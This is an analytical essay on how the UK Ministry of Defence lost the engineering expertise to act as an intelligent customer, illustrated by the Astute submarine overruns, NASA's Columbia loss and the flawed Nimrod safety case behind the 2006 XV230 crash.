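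In June 2006 the ministry set out a plan to cut the DLO from 27,000 staff in October 2004 to 21,600 by March 2008, a reduction of another fifth. The total number of people who left is hard to establish because the figures of 43,000 for 2000 and 27,000 for 2004 may not cover the same units, and the DLO had become part of DE&S by March 2008. All these totals also include staff who were not engineers.

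### The posts and checks that went

The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF in 2000, and the Support Authority Reviews ended with it. Full airworthiness audits, which some officials had regarded as an imposition that added no value, became rarer and did not properly return until late 2005. Audits of the project teams continued, but they mostly checked whether staff followed procedures. Auditors praised the Nimrod team during the same years that it mishandled the aircraft's safety case. In February 2004 they called its safety management system "comprehensive and robust (albeit probably expensive)", and in September 2005 other auditors praised its training records and hazard database.

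The committee that monitored the airworthiness of the ministry's fixed-wing aircraft kept meeting, but its chairs became less and less senior. Terry had chaired it as Chief Engineer. By January 2004 the chair was a group captain, three ranks lower, and in June it was a pilot with no engineering background. That year officials seriously discussed abolishing the committee. Baber wrote to object, and it survived.

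A less visible loss was the analysis of fault records. If the same joint leaks on a dozen aircraft, the design may be at fault, but only someone who reads the whole fleet's records will notice. An intelligent customer must first be able to notice that work is needed, and for an old aircraft much of the evidence is in these records. The RAF once had its own analysts to study them. As savings targets tightened, the DLO made deep cuts among staff who did not directly serve the front line, and in 2004 it merged the technical support for aircraft, ships and land equipment to save posts. The aircraft teams could not do the analysis themselves or afford to buy it. Haddon-Cave found that nobody had tracked the trend in the Nimrod's leaks or studied the history of failures in its air ducts.

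By April 2002 the RAF had also lost more than half of the flight safety staff it had in 1996. That month the ministry folded the Inspectorate of Flight Safety into the new Defence Aviation Safety Centre, which covered all three services. The centre's director was not an inspector and could audit only the services' headquarters, not the stations where people flew and repaired aircraft. Role Office staff dispersed to several bases in about 2005, when two headquarters merged on a site too small for both. People at the Nimrod base could not tell Haddon-Cave where the office now was.

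Fewer engineers supervised the team leaders. Baber was an aeronautical engineer, but from 2002 to 2005 he reported in turn to a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, who could hardly check how he managed airworthiness. The Nimrod base had no head of engineering for about two years from early 2005, because the RAF was trialling a different way to run the station.

In April 2005 the ministry also removed the two-star officer from the chain of letters of delegation, so team leaders received their airworthiness authority directly from four-star officers, who had far less time for each of them. Baber said he felt "abandoned". The ministry later reversed the change. Baber's own letter of delegation, from November 2003, had 31 paragraphs. It put great emphasis on the DLO's change programme, and his responsibility for airworthiness came in the last paragraph.

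Haddon-Cave describes a widespread view in these years that many posts no longer needed an engineer. The argument was that industry was doing more of the support work and that a modern organisation needed business skills. But the more engineering a company does for the ministry, the more the ministry needs to be an intelligent customer, with someone who can tell whether the company has done the work well.

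He admitted that he could not isolate the effect of any single loss, and his conclusion that the losses together weakened the system rests largely on their timing and on what witnesses told him. Still, many of them removed people who might have questioned the Nimrod team's work, and it is hard to see what replaced those people.

### The warnings of 2002 and 2003

The DLO's own safety staff reported the problem at the time. In its safety report for 2002, the director responsible for safety described a recurrent difficulty with "an ever decreasing pool of suitably qualified and experienced personnel". In his foreword, Cowan called the year "challenging" for the safety community.

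The report for 2003 named lack of resources as the most significant risk to the DLO's safety and environmental performance. Its section on aircraft reported the team leaders' view that continued pressure on funding could affect safety in the medium to longer term. According to the report, no aircraft's airworthiness had suffered so far, but a lack of money had kept the DLO from making some modifications that would have improved it. The DLO's business plan for the same year, which governed spending, listed 12 top-level risks, none of which concerned safety.

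In December 2002 Advantage Technical Consulting reported that project teams did not get an authoritative or early enough view of who had to do what to manage safety. It recommended a two-star champion for equipment safety, but the ministry did not appoint one. In January 2005 the Defence Aviation Safety Centre said that people saw the airworthiness system as a "confusing and seemingly dysfunctional whole".

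None of these warnings obliged anyone to stop. The MoD had no equivalent of Licence Condition 36, the nuclear industry's rule on reorganisations, although it came fairly close to recognising the need for one. In 1999 an internal working group concluded that the Strategic Defence Review would significantly affect safety management and proposed a Defence Safety Authority to oversee it. The group's members could not agree on a structure, and the ministry did not create a body of that name until 2015.

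The ministry finally adopted a rule on organisational change in 2006, when it amended its safety manual, JSP 815. Before any significant change, an organisation had to record its existing safety arrangements, analyse how the change would affect them and justify the change. It also had to review the effects afterwards. In the amendment, the ministry acknowledged that an organisation could lose critical knowledge and expertise if a change was badly planned. Haddon-Cave did not accept the earlier lack of a rule as an excuse because, in his view, common sense had always required leaders to think about such effects.

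The new rule was weaker than the nuclear one. The team that proposed a change also assessed it, and had to consult safety specialists only where this was "appropriate and proportionate". The amendment also did not give any regulator the power to halt a reorganisation.

The cuts continued. *UK Defence*, a submission to MPs in the 2007–08 session from Prospect, the union that represents defence engineers and scientists, described plans to shrink the safety and engineering directorate of DE&S to 630 posts and then by another 15 per cent. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of that directorate, was to lose 35 per cent of its posts, leaving 15 by 2011. One cause was a Treasury limit on administration costs. Prospect said the ministry counted every civilian in DE&S as administration, including the divers and underwater engineers who recover aircraft and vessels lost at sea. Prospect was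 defending its members' jobs, but it also quoted the nuclear regulator's own warning that the cuts' potential effect was "dramatic".

### How many engineers did the MoD lose?

Nobody knows how the MoD lost its in-house engineers. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Engineering in government* (2012) cited an earlier committee's finding that the government had kept no central record of its engineers since the mid-1980s, although it kept such records for economists and statisticians. The Government Office for Science's *The future of the Civil Service* (2013) reported that detailed information on the profession was still missing and that the criteria for counting someone as a scientist or engineer had changed so often that long-term trends were hard to identify.

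Hansard (1981) gives staff figures for 1972 and 1981 for the Procurement Executive, which then bought the ministry's equipment, though reorganisations mean the two years are not exactly comparable. Professional, technological and scientific staff fell by about 5 per cent over those nine years, while the organisation as a whole shrank by 16 per cent. At that time the ministry was mostly cutting other staff and, by comparison, protecting its specialists.

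Later figures vary widely with the definition of an engineer. Government Science and Engineering's *The secret engineering society* (2021) refers to around 55,000 engineers and technicians in defence, but this includes the armed forces, so it presumably covers many people who repair equipment and would never review a safety case. DE&S says on its careers page that its engineering function has about 3,400 staff, more than twice the number of engineers recorded across the entire civil service in 2012.

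| Date | Number | Who the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1972 | 11,331 and 6,962 | Professional and technological staff, and scientists, in the Procurement Executive | Hansard |
| February 1981 | 10,816 and 6,604 | The same two groups | Hansard |
| About 2011 | About 1,100 | Members of a voluntary civil service network with an engineering background | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee |
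| 2012 | 1,540 | Civil servants in all departments who gave engineering as their profession in a survey; probably too low | Government Office for Science |
| 2021 | About 55,000 | Engineers and technicians across defence, including the armed forces | Government Science and Engineering |
| Undated, recent | About 3,400 | The engineering function of DE&S, including scientists, safety staff and support specialists | DE&S |

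The data on total civilian staff are much better. The National Audit Office's *Reforming the civilian workforce* (2019) puts the MoD's civilian workforce at 133,200 in 1995 and 57,100 in October 2018, a fall of 57 per cent. The UK Defence Journal's *MOD civil service shrinks by over half since 1995* reports ministry figures that exclude civilians hired locally overseas and show a fall of more than 53 per cent by April 2025.

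The proportion of engineers the MoD lost could be higher or lower than the proportion of staff it lost overall. The Government Office for Science thought that, as far as it could tell, the number of scientists and engineers had roughly followed the size of the civil service as a whole, but this was a tentative judgement about all departments. The MoD's total also fell for many reasons. Between 2010 and 2015, for example, it lost staff by handing the Met Office to another department, privatising some catering and leaving bases in Germany. By contrast, the privatisation of the research company QinetiQ took a large body of scientists and engineers out of the public sector.

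Figures for individual groups of specialists are rare. In *The Strategic Defence and Security Review and the National Security Strategy* (2011), Prospect told MPs, citing a newspaper report, that the ministry had cut its nuclear experts at the Faslane submarine base from 42 to 4. Staff responsible for safety were transferring to the contractor, so their knowledge may have stayed on the site, but the MoD had far fewer people of its own who could judge the contractor's work.

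The National Audit Office found that the MoD had never assessed how the cuts of 2010 to 2015 had affected its capabilities. By 2018 it was short of 1,650 civilians in 12 skilled trades, 17 per cent below what it needed, and science and engineering were among the worst affected. The MoD had cut staff on a much larger scale than British Energy but, like British Energy, without a clear idea of which skills it had to keep.

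### When did the decline begin?

Haddon-Cave's account of the failures starts in 1998, but David Hill, a former MoD engineer, traces them to an earlier policy. In *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, Hill says that the Air Member for Supply and Organisation, a senior RAF officer, developed this policy in 1987 and issued it in January 1988. According to Hill, it ran down the airworthiness system, and the organisations under the Chief Engineer continued it throughout the 1990s even though they regularly received internal audits describing its effects. Hill says that Haddon-Cave received this evidence and left it out of the report without explaining why.

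On this account, the golden period was part of the decline. Hill also thinks better of Baber than Haddon-Cave does. Hill argues that the regulations already required a continuous safety case task for the Nimrod, but Baber inherited none. He did more than his predecessors by commissioning one, even if his staff and the contractor then managed it badly.

If Haddon-Cave is right, bringing back a chief engineer and proper audits would restore most of what the RAF had lost. But Hill's account implies that the RAF had both while the damage was being done, so bringing them back may not be enough.

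Haddon-Cave's evidence for what happened after 1998 is strong. He could quote the corporate plans, the McKinsey papers and the DLO's safety reports, and the dates when posts disappeared are not in doubt. His praise for the years before 1998 is less well supported. The rules and reviews certainly existed, but his judgement of how well they worked comes largely from witnesses looking back a decade later, after a fatal accident under the system that followed.

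Some of the evidence in Haddon-Cave's own chapter points to an earlier start. The Nimrod review team reported in July 1998, too soon after the defence review to be describing its effects. The team said its findings endorsed those of surveys and visits over the previous two years, so the shortage of people and experience at the Nimrod base goes back to at least 1996, when the Chief Engineer was still in charge. Haddon-Cave treats the report as a prophecy, but it is at least as valuable for its evidence about the past. The RAF's losses of flight safety staff also date from 1996. The defence budget had been falling since the end of the Cold War, and by the late 1990s the RAF's logistics budget had accumulated a shortfall of about 20 per cent.

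None of this evidence goes back to 1987. Hill attaches the 1998 review to the page, but a report from that year cannot show what a policy did in 1988. The policy and the early audits would be much better evidence. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1989) that the Procurement Executive was short of staff by then, especially in electronics and information technology. But the minister attributed this largely to a shortage that also affected other employers, and the Procurement Executive was a separate organisation from the RAF engineers Hill has in mind. Staff counts might have settled the question, but the government stopped keeping them just before the disputed period.

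Hill's complaint about Haddon-Cave's silence on the 1987 policy is fair. The inquiry's terms of reference covered the Nimrod from 1979 onwards, so the policy was within its scope, and Haddon-Cave could have explained why he gave it no weight. The available evidence indicates that staffing and funding were already falling by the mid-1990s, and the decline may have begun earlier. For a few years the RAF still had senior engineers with the rank and knowledge to ask how the shortages were affecting its aircraft. After 1998 the ministry dismantled most of this senior engineering capacity too.

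## Why does contracting out engineering weaken the customer's judgement?

The staff cuts would have done less damage if the remaining engineers had kept their engineering work, because they would have kept learning from it. But much of that work was going to industry. *Contractorisation of UK Defence*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes steady growth in outsourcing since the 1980s and attributes it to the need to cut costs, keep forces able to deploy abroad, and invest in equipment and infrastructure. Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* lists the outsourcing of jobs once done by people in uniform among the trends that the 1998 defence review intensified.

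### How the skills disappear

Engineers learn to judge designs largely by making them and finding out what was wrong with them. A young engineer might lay out the pipes in a submarine compartment and learn from a fitter that the next pipe to be installed would block access to one of the valves. Twenty years later, that engineer will probably check the valves first when a contractor submits a drawing. Someone who has only read finished drawings has mostly seen layouts after other people had removed such mistakes.

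The MoD used to train its submarine designers through this kind of experience. Its corps of ship designers, the Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, sent members on tours of duty at dockyards and shipyards. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a study for the MoD by the American research institute RAND, credits the corps with giving the ministry the competence to act as design authority for its own submarines. The corps stopped recruiting when the government decided that industry could do more of the work.

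A decision like that can take years to show its effects. A team of 30 engineers with 30-year careers might recruit one person and lose one to retirement each year. If it takes ten years to learn enough to lead a design review, 20 of the 30 can do it. If the team stops recruiting but keeps its work, it will still have 20 such people a decade later, because one junior becomes ready for each senior who retires. It will look as capable as before and cost a third less, but it will have no juniors. Even if it starts recruiting again that year, the number who can lead a review will fall to ten over the following decade, while the recruits learn.

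If a contractor takes over the work at the start, the decline begins at once because the juniors already in the team stop learning. After ten years, the team will have 20 people with at least ten years' service, but only ten of them will be able to lead a review.

Some senior people will leave early. A contractor that takes over the work has good reason to hire those who know it, and the customer may then pay for the advice of its own former staff, as British Energy did. Others stay but turn to different skills. Haddon-Cave's chapter opens with a quotation from a former senior RAF officer, who recalled that officers in the late 1990s had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 anyone who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of the budget.

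The specialists who remain have more contracts to supervise and less time for each. In several fields British Energy was down to a single expert. The customer also loses its own source of information. An organisation that does some of the design work knows roughly how long it takes, what it costs and where it tends to go wrong. Without that experience, the customer has to rely on the supplier's reports for the facts it needs to check the supplier's work.

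This kind of loss is hard to see from inside. It takes an expert to notice that a review was shallow, so an organisation with few experts will hear few complaints. Nobody in-house can then do the next job, which becomes a reason to contract that out too. More procedures are unlikely to help. The Royal Institution of Naval Architects told an Australian Senate inquiry into defence procurement that "systems are not going to overcome basic inabilities", according to the Parliament of Australia. Haddon-Cave took a similar view of the MoD. He put the undervaluing and dilution of engineers first among the ministry's weaknesses in personnel, according to the British Armed Forces Federation's summary, *Nimrod Review*.

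### When a customer can safely buy what it could not make

Many organisations buy things they could not make and come to no harm. An army can see whether boots fit when they are delivered, and it knows within weeks how much fuel a new lorry uses. Because the buyer discovers poor quality soon enough to withhold payment or go elsewhere next time, a seller who cuts corners loses money.

The buyer of a safety case may find out how good it is only after an accident, or never. Economists use the term "credence good" for something a buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example, because a driver whose engine now runs well still can't tell whether it needed the new part. Safety analysis is also hard to judge because accidents are rare, so a bad analysis usually leads to the same result as a good one.

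A customer who cannot tell a thorough safety case from a superficial one will take the lower bid. Suppose a thorough safety case costs £1 million and a superficial one £600,000, and that each superficial one leaves a 2 per cent chance of a fatal accident that a thorough one would have prevented. If the customer buys ten from the cheaper firm, the chance that none of them leads to such an accident is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 per cent. The cheaper firm will therefore probably end up with an excellent record, while the thorough firm will have lost ten contracts. The economist George Akerlof described the same process in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who cannot recognise a good car will not pay extra for one, so the owners of good cars stop offering them for sale.

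Buyers can protect themselves by making the seller pay for failures, but that works badly when the loss is larger than the seller can bear, or when the customer stays responsible regardless of the contract. They can also rely on the seller's reputation, but that means little if failures take decades to appear. If they hire an inspector, they have to judge whether to trust the inspector's work.

All of this assumes the seller knows how good its product is. When a design is new and complicated, the seller may not know either, so its honesty does little to protect the customer.

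### The Astute submarines

Before it ordered the Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines, the MoD knew a great deal about the submarines it bought. Hundreds of MoD and navy engineers worked on the initial designs, according to RAND. The ministry was design authority and prime contractor, and supplied much of the equipment, including the reactor plant. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness did the detailed design and built the submarines. About 50 people worked at the yard for the MoD's overseer, who could approve small changes on the spot. A separate team collected cost data there, partly to help estimate the price of future submarines.

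By the early 1990s the government wanted to shrink, and the MoD thought the yard had made excessive profits on the previous submarines, the Vanguard class. For Astute, the ministry decided to let industry lead. The winning company would be the design authority, buy nearly all the equipment, and pay for any overrun above a maximum price. The ministry described its role as "eyes on, hands off". It abolished the overseer's organisation and the one that inspected finished submarines, and cut its staff at Barrow to two naval officers and two civilians.

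The two bids submitted in June 1995 came from teams led by VSEL and GEC Marconi. VSEL owned the Barrow yard and had built most of Britain's nuclear submarines, while GEC Marconi was a defence electronics company that had never designed a submarine. The MoD preferred GEC's bid because it was cheaper and seemed innovative. One RAND interviewee called VSEL's "an expensive and dull design", but RAND concluded that VSEL's price was more realistic.

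GEC bought VSEL that same month, but kept the two bidding teams apart until it had won the contract. The staff at Barrow, who were best able to judge GEC's bid, therefore could not read it until the ministry had accepted it. When they did, they realised that GEC's team had not grasped the size of the task.

The contract of March 1997 covered the design, the first three submarines and some years of support for £2.4 billion, which was less than both GEC's original bid and the MoD's estimate. During the negotiations the reserve for unforeseen problems had shrunk from £451 million to £133 million. Both sides expected computer-aided design to save a lot of labour, though neither had used it on a submarine, and it added to the cost. The MoD also assumed that only four of the 13 major systems would need new designs, but ten did.

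The ministry had expected skilled people to follow the work into industry, but many had already retired or changed careers. GEC set up its design office at Farnborough and did not bring in the experienced designers at Barrow. The Barrow yard had shrunk from more than 13,000 employees to about 3,000. According to RAND, industry was losing its ability to be an "intelligent provider" while the MoD was losing its ability to be an intelligent customer.

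The contract tied payments to measures such as the length of pipe and cable installed, so the yard installed pipe and cable before the design was complete and later had to rip some of it out. Anyone can measure the length of pipe installed, but judging whether it is in the right place requires a finished design and someone who understands it.

Neither the MoD nor the contractor had an effective way to measure progress. They did not establish until August 2002, more than five years after signing the contract, that the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. RAND doubts that the MoD could have done much if it had known earlier, because it had given away the authority to challenge the designer. The MoD was also reluctant to ask for changes, in case they raised the price.

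The maximum price did not hold. In December 2003 the MoD agreed to add about £430 million to the contract, while BAE Systems, which had taken over GEC's defence business, accepted about £250 million of the overrun. The price rose by another £580 million in 2007. To rescue the design, the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, which assigned about 100 designers and managers to the project and eventually supplied its director at Barrow. RAND, citing the National Audit Office, reported that in 2009 the expected cost was £1.35 billion (53 per cent) above the original contract price and the first submarine's delivery was 57 months late.

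Maintenance suffered because no one could judge its quality until later. The MoD had wanted the contractor to support the first Astute submarines in service, to give it a reason to make them cheap to maintain. The two sides put off pricing this support and dropped it from the deal in 2003, when the contractor still could not name a price. RAND expects some of the resulting design choices to make maintenance harder, for example where pipes or cables block the removal of large equipment. Several people it interviewed nevertheless thought Astute would have a better maintenance package than earlier classes.

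Under the 1997 contract, the ministry also kept some of the largest risks. It remained ultimately responsible for nuclear safety, in effect insured the submarines, and paid for any safety upgrades that regulators demanded. After 2003 it took back much of the remaining risk.

| | Vanguard class | Astute, 1997 contract | Astute, by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design authority | MoD | Prime contractor | MoD from the fourth submarine on, and for the first three once in service |
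| MoD staff at Barrow | About 50 | 4 | More than 30 |
| Main bearer of financial risk | MoD | Prime contractor, above the maximum price | MoD for much of it |
| Detailed technical requirements in the contract | No comparable figure | About 13,000 | About 3,000 for the first three submarines |

By the middle of the decade, the MoD was asking RAND what capabilities it needed to manage submarine programmes effectively, one of four questions listed in RAND's *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*. RAND's answer, in *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 2*, described a ministry that had largely transferred its responsibilities for buying submarines to a prime contractor and was trying to "reengage". Today the Submarine Delivery Agency, an MoD body, is the design authority for new submarines and certifies them as safe to operate. Industry has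 also found recovery hard. Scott's *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* describes a difficult quarter of a century before 2026, in which industry's loss of knowledge and skills affected everything from design to commissioning.

The loss of MoD engineers explains only part of the overrun. Almost 20 years had passed since the Vanguards were designed, and a gap that long would have hurt the programme under any contract. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years, inflation was higher than the contract assumed, and BAE Systems complained of more demanding nuclear regulation. Nobody has worked out how much each of these cost. RAND relied on earlier reports and on interviews with people at the MoD and BAE Systems, who already knew how badly things had gone. The link to lost expertise seems strongest for two of the ministry's failures, accepting a price that was too low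 and taking five years to notice the trouble. The evidence is almost entirely about cost and delay, and doesn't show that the submarines are unsafe.

### NASA and the shuttle Columbia

On safety, Haddon-Cave used the example of the American space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back from orbit on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew. In 1996, NASA had handed the daily running of the shuttle to a single company, United Space Alliance. NASA's own staff did less direct checking and more monitoring of the contractor's performance, which NASA called moving from "oversight" to "insight".

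During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers at Boeing, another contractor, estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which its developers had tested only against debris hundreds of times smaller. NASA's managers accepted the reassuring conclusion. A customer who asked what experiments supported the model, as in the earlier fire-risk example, would have had good reason to reject that conclusion.

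But in the Columbia case, NASA still had people able to doubt the analysis. The official accident investigation reported later that year that some NASA engineers were worried enough to seek photographs of the wing in orbit, and that managers did not pursue the requests. Those running the mission gave the engineers' doubts too little weight. The RAF's old rule about placing engineers directly above and below any non-engineer dealt with the same danger.

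NASA had been looking for better models at the time, and had studied how the US Navy ran its submarine programme through a series of meetings and visits. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), dated six weeks before the accident, reported on this work. The accident investigators later recommended the navy's approach too, partly because its technical authorities are independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

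### The case for contracting out

Companies often know more about design than any government office could. When the Astute submarine programme was in trouble, people from another company rescued it, and the MoD had no design office of its own that could have done so. Even during the Vanguard programme, the MoD looked to the shipbuilder for expertise in naval architecture.

In-house experts can also be part of the problem. RAND partly blames the influence of the MoD's technical specialists for the 13,000 requirements in the Astute contract, some of which specified particular fasteners and some of which conflicted with each other. Decades of close work between the ministry and the Barrow yard had also failed to keep the yard's methods up to date. It still limited pipes to two metres, the length a worker could carry into the hull, so a great many welds were needed. *The case for markets in defence*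 (2023), from the IEA, a free-market think tank, objects that the armed forces provide and maintain aircraft over their whole lives without facing competition for the work. Some reformers wanted to go much further, and in 2009 Bernard Gray proposed that a contractor should run DE&S itself.

Duplicating expertise is expensive, though how expensive depends on what the customer keeps. If each MoD engineer cost £100,000 a year, keeping the 46 posts cut at Barrow would have cost about £28 million from 1997 to 2003. The posts would have paid for themselves if they had prevented 2 per cent of the eventual overrun.

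A complete design team is much harder to justify. At the same rate, 300 designers would have cost £600 million over the 20 years between one class and the next, and with little to design they would still have lost much of their skill. RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* examined for the US Navy whether shipyards should keep more designers than they needed during a gap or let the workforce shrink and rebuild it later.

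In its study of Astute, RAND thought that hiring a single prime contractor was probably right, and that the mistake was to choose an inexperienced one and then stop monitoring it. It did not recommend that the MoD go back to designing submarines itself. It advised making contractors responsible for the risks they can control, such as productivity, and leaving the rest with the government. Competent suppliers may prefer a customer that oversees them and divides risk in this way. According to the Parliament of Australia, companies there argued that the defence department needs a very deep understanding of anything it buys from overseas.

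### Telling good outsourcing from bad

A customer can find out whether it still has enough expertise by recording who discovers the contractor's mistakes, and when. If its own staff find a fair share of the serious ones before delivery, they can still judge the work. If nearly all of them are found by the contractor or in service, the customer is probably just receiving reports. It could test this directly by planting a few errors in a safety report and seeing whether its reviewers catch them.

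A customer that understands the work should be able to predict the price before it sees the bids, and explain any large difference afterwards. The MoD had its own estimate for Astute but signed for less, so it also matters whether anyone has to justify overriding the experts. Two other useful questions are when a team last did the work itself, which the British Energy auditors asked, and where the reviewers' successors are learning it. Secondment to the contractor may be a good way for them to learn, provided they come back.

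Comparisons between projects would be even better evidence, especially comparisons of similar equipment bought with different amounts of in-house engineering. The Vanguard and Astute submarine classes are the obvious pair. The yard built the Vanguards within their approved budgets under close MoD control, but too much else changed between the two programmes for the comparison to be conclusive.

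## How did the MoD come to accept a faulty safety case for the Nimrod?

The Nimrod MR2 was a long-range patrol aircraft based on the Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan while supporting coalition troops. Eleven minutes later, the crew had warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. The crew turned towards Kandahar and dived, but the aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board.

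Escaped fuel had caught fire on a hot duct in a bay near the root of the right wing. The duct could reach 400°C. The bay had no fire extinguishers, and the crew could not get into it. Three design decisions over 20 years had brought fuel and heat together there. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969 to carry hot air from one engine to another. A column on the accident by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, explains that this let crews shut engines down and restart them in flight. British Aerospace connected an extra cooling unit to the duct in about 1979, and made the mid-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source.

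By then the aircraft had a safety case, which the Nimrod project team and its contractors had worked on from April 2001 to March 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Several people were supposed to check the work and had chances to do so when the team set it up, when BAE Systems analysed the hazards, when it handed over its reports, and when the team dealt with the remaining hazards.

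### Setting up the work

According to Haddon-Cave, regulations did not require safety cases for military aircraft until September 2002, so the team started early. Hill, the former MoD engineer, thinks the requirement was older. The team had therefore recognised that it needed the work, which is the first thing an intelligent customer must do, but it did much worse at specifying and supervising it.

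The team hired BAE Systems, which had absorbed the companies that designed the Nimrod, to find the hazards and assess them in the first two phases. The team itself was to carry out the third phase, deciding what to do about any hazards that remained. QinetiQ, the recently privatised defence research company, was the independent adviser.

Wing Commander Michael Eagles, the team member responsible for the aircraft itself, was supposed to manage the project. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, Haddon-Cave found that Eagles had delegated it "wholesale" to Frank Walsh, a civilian safety manager without the experience or competence to run it. Haddon-Cave severely criticised some of Walsh's later conduct, but said that nobody should have put him in that position with so little supervision. Baber, the team leader, had introduced a safety management plan, but the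 team didn't follow it.

The team also never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ was involved throughout but never clarified its role. An auditor, unlike an adviser, has to look for problems without being asked. If the team thought QinetiQ was auditing BAE's work and QinetiQ thought it was only advising, each could believe that someone else had read the reports.

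Teams may have had little help in drawing up such an appointment when the work began. The Safety Management Offices Group's *Guidance for Integrated Project Teams for Use in Contracting*, a 75-page MoD guide to hiring an independent safety auditor, is dated 1 June 2004, three years after the work began but before the team accepted BAE's work. A team that read it that summer could still have corrected the mistake.

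A competent customer would also have noticed at this stage that the plan barely involved the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped draw up the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. Staff there could have told BAE where the aircraft leaked and how long the duct stayed hot on a normal flight. The MoD already employed them, so their advice would have cost very little.

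### BAE's analysis

BAE's work cost about £400,000, according to Aerossurance. An aviation forum contributor who signed as Ed, apparently a Nimrod crew member, said the whole safety case ran to almost 2,000 pages, though he had seen little of it.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE had planned the work badly, rushed it and cut corners, and that its reports were full of mistakes about the aircraft and the size of the risks. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an article by a former Health and Safety Executive specialist who met him during the inquiry, he compared the exercise to archaeology because people dug out old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for ways in which it was unsafe.

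The biggest problem with the safety case was that BAE had not finished it. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning they still needed work before anyone could say they were under control, and 30 per cent "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. The hazard that later destroyed XV230 was in both groups. An analyst could hardly close a hazard without rating it, so the unclassified hazards were probably all open too, which would mean about 60 per cent of the total had been closed. For many of the open hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation of "further work".

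Even a reviewer with no knowledge of aircraft would have seen that the job was incomplete by counting the open hazards on the list.

Finding the errors in the finished part was harder. *DesCert* (2022), a study of how to design systems so that others can certify them, argues that no evaluator could find all the flaws in a safety case that tried to cover every possible source of failure in full. It suggests that the Nimrod safety case drew attention away from a simple requirement, that fuel must not meet a source of ignition outside the engines' combustion chambers. A reviewer who started from that rule could have asked for a list of every place where a fuel pipe ran close to something hot, which would have included the bay near the wing root.

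The next question would have been how the crew could detect and put out a fire in each of those places. Haddon-Cave said in his speech that the safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay. Ed wrote that in some places it relied on warnings and suppressants that did not exist, and in others it ignored ones that did. He attributed these errors to engineers' assumptions about how crews used the aircraft.

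### The acceptance meetings of 2004

BAE presented its work to the team and QinetiQ at a series of meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave later found that BAE gave its customer the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified.

Haddon-Cave placed most of the blame within BAE on three managers. Chris Lowe, the chief airworthiness engineer, hoped the project would raise his standing and bring the company similar work, according to The Independent. Haddon-Cave thought Lowe's priority was to deliver an impressive set of reports on time. Richard Oldfield, who led the task, did not admit the large gaps in the analysis, and Eric Prince, who managed flight systems and avionics, was also prepared to let the customer be misled.

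The MoD team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully or checking them in any other way. The person QinetiQ sent to the critical meeting had not been properly briefed and asked no useful questions. QinetiQ then signed off the work too without anyone there having read any of BAE's reports, which was contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. Martyn Mahy, its task manager, either gave or approved the signatures. Colin Blagrove, its technical assurance manager, was supposed to make sure that QinetiQ signed nothing it shouldn't, but he did not stop the sign-off.

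Asking at the meeting how many hazards were still open, and whether any of them could destroy the aircraft, would probably have been enough, because BAE would then have had to admit the gap or lie about it directly.

Haddon-Cave thought it unfortunate that the MoD and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions", according to Human Factors 101. He also called the MoD's monitoring of BAE the "antonym of intelligent" and wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking".

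BAE gave the safety case a bronze award in its own innovation scheme, according to a forum exchange between ShortFatOne and eal401 (2007).

### Hazard H73

After the handover, the team still had to deal with the hazards BAE had left open. One of them, H73, was the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. The team rated it "Tolerable", but Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not.

A fire in that bay could destroy the aircraft, so the rating could be right only if such a fire was extremely unlikely. Estimating that likelihood depends heavily on knowing how crews use the aircraft. As a hypothetical example, suppose that fuel leaks onto the duct once in 10,000 flying hours and always ignites if the duct is hot. An analyst who assumes that the duct is hot for 1 per cent of each flight will estimate one fire in a million flying hours. If crews actually keep it hot for 80 per cent of each flight,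 the true rate is one in 12,500.

Walsh assessed the hazards himself, in what Haddon-Cave called a "slapdash" manner. When he realised that he had overlooked important matters, he did not tell his superiors and in effect covered up his mistakes. Haddon-Cave considered this his most serious failing. But the mistakes were also easy to hide, because no one above him was checking the ratings.

In November 2004 the duct to the cooling unit burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the team did not consider what it meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case, which it finished in March 2005. A competent reviewer would have gone back to every hazard that involved the duct, starting with those that were still open.

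XV230 flew for another 18 months. That was probably too short to redesign the bay, but the MoD had quicker options. After another Nimrod leaked fuel in November 2007, the MoD stopped mid-air refuelling across the fleet. It could have done the same in 2005, or restricted the use of the duct, if anyone had understood the danger.

Haddon-Cave's claim that a proper safety case would have prevented the accident is therefore plausible, but he states it too confidently. Someone would also have had to act on the finding, at a time when the DLO was already delaying some safety improvements for lack of money.

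### Replies and objections

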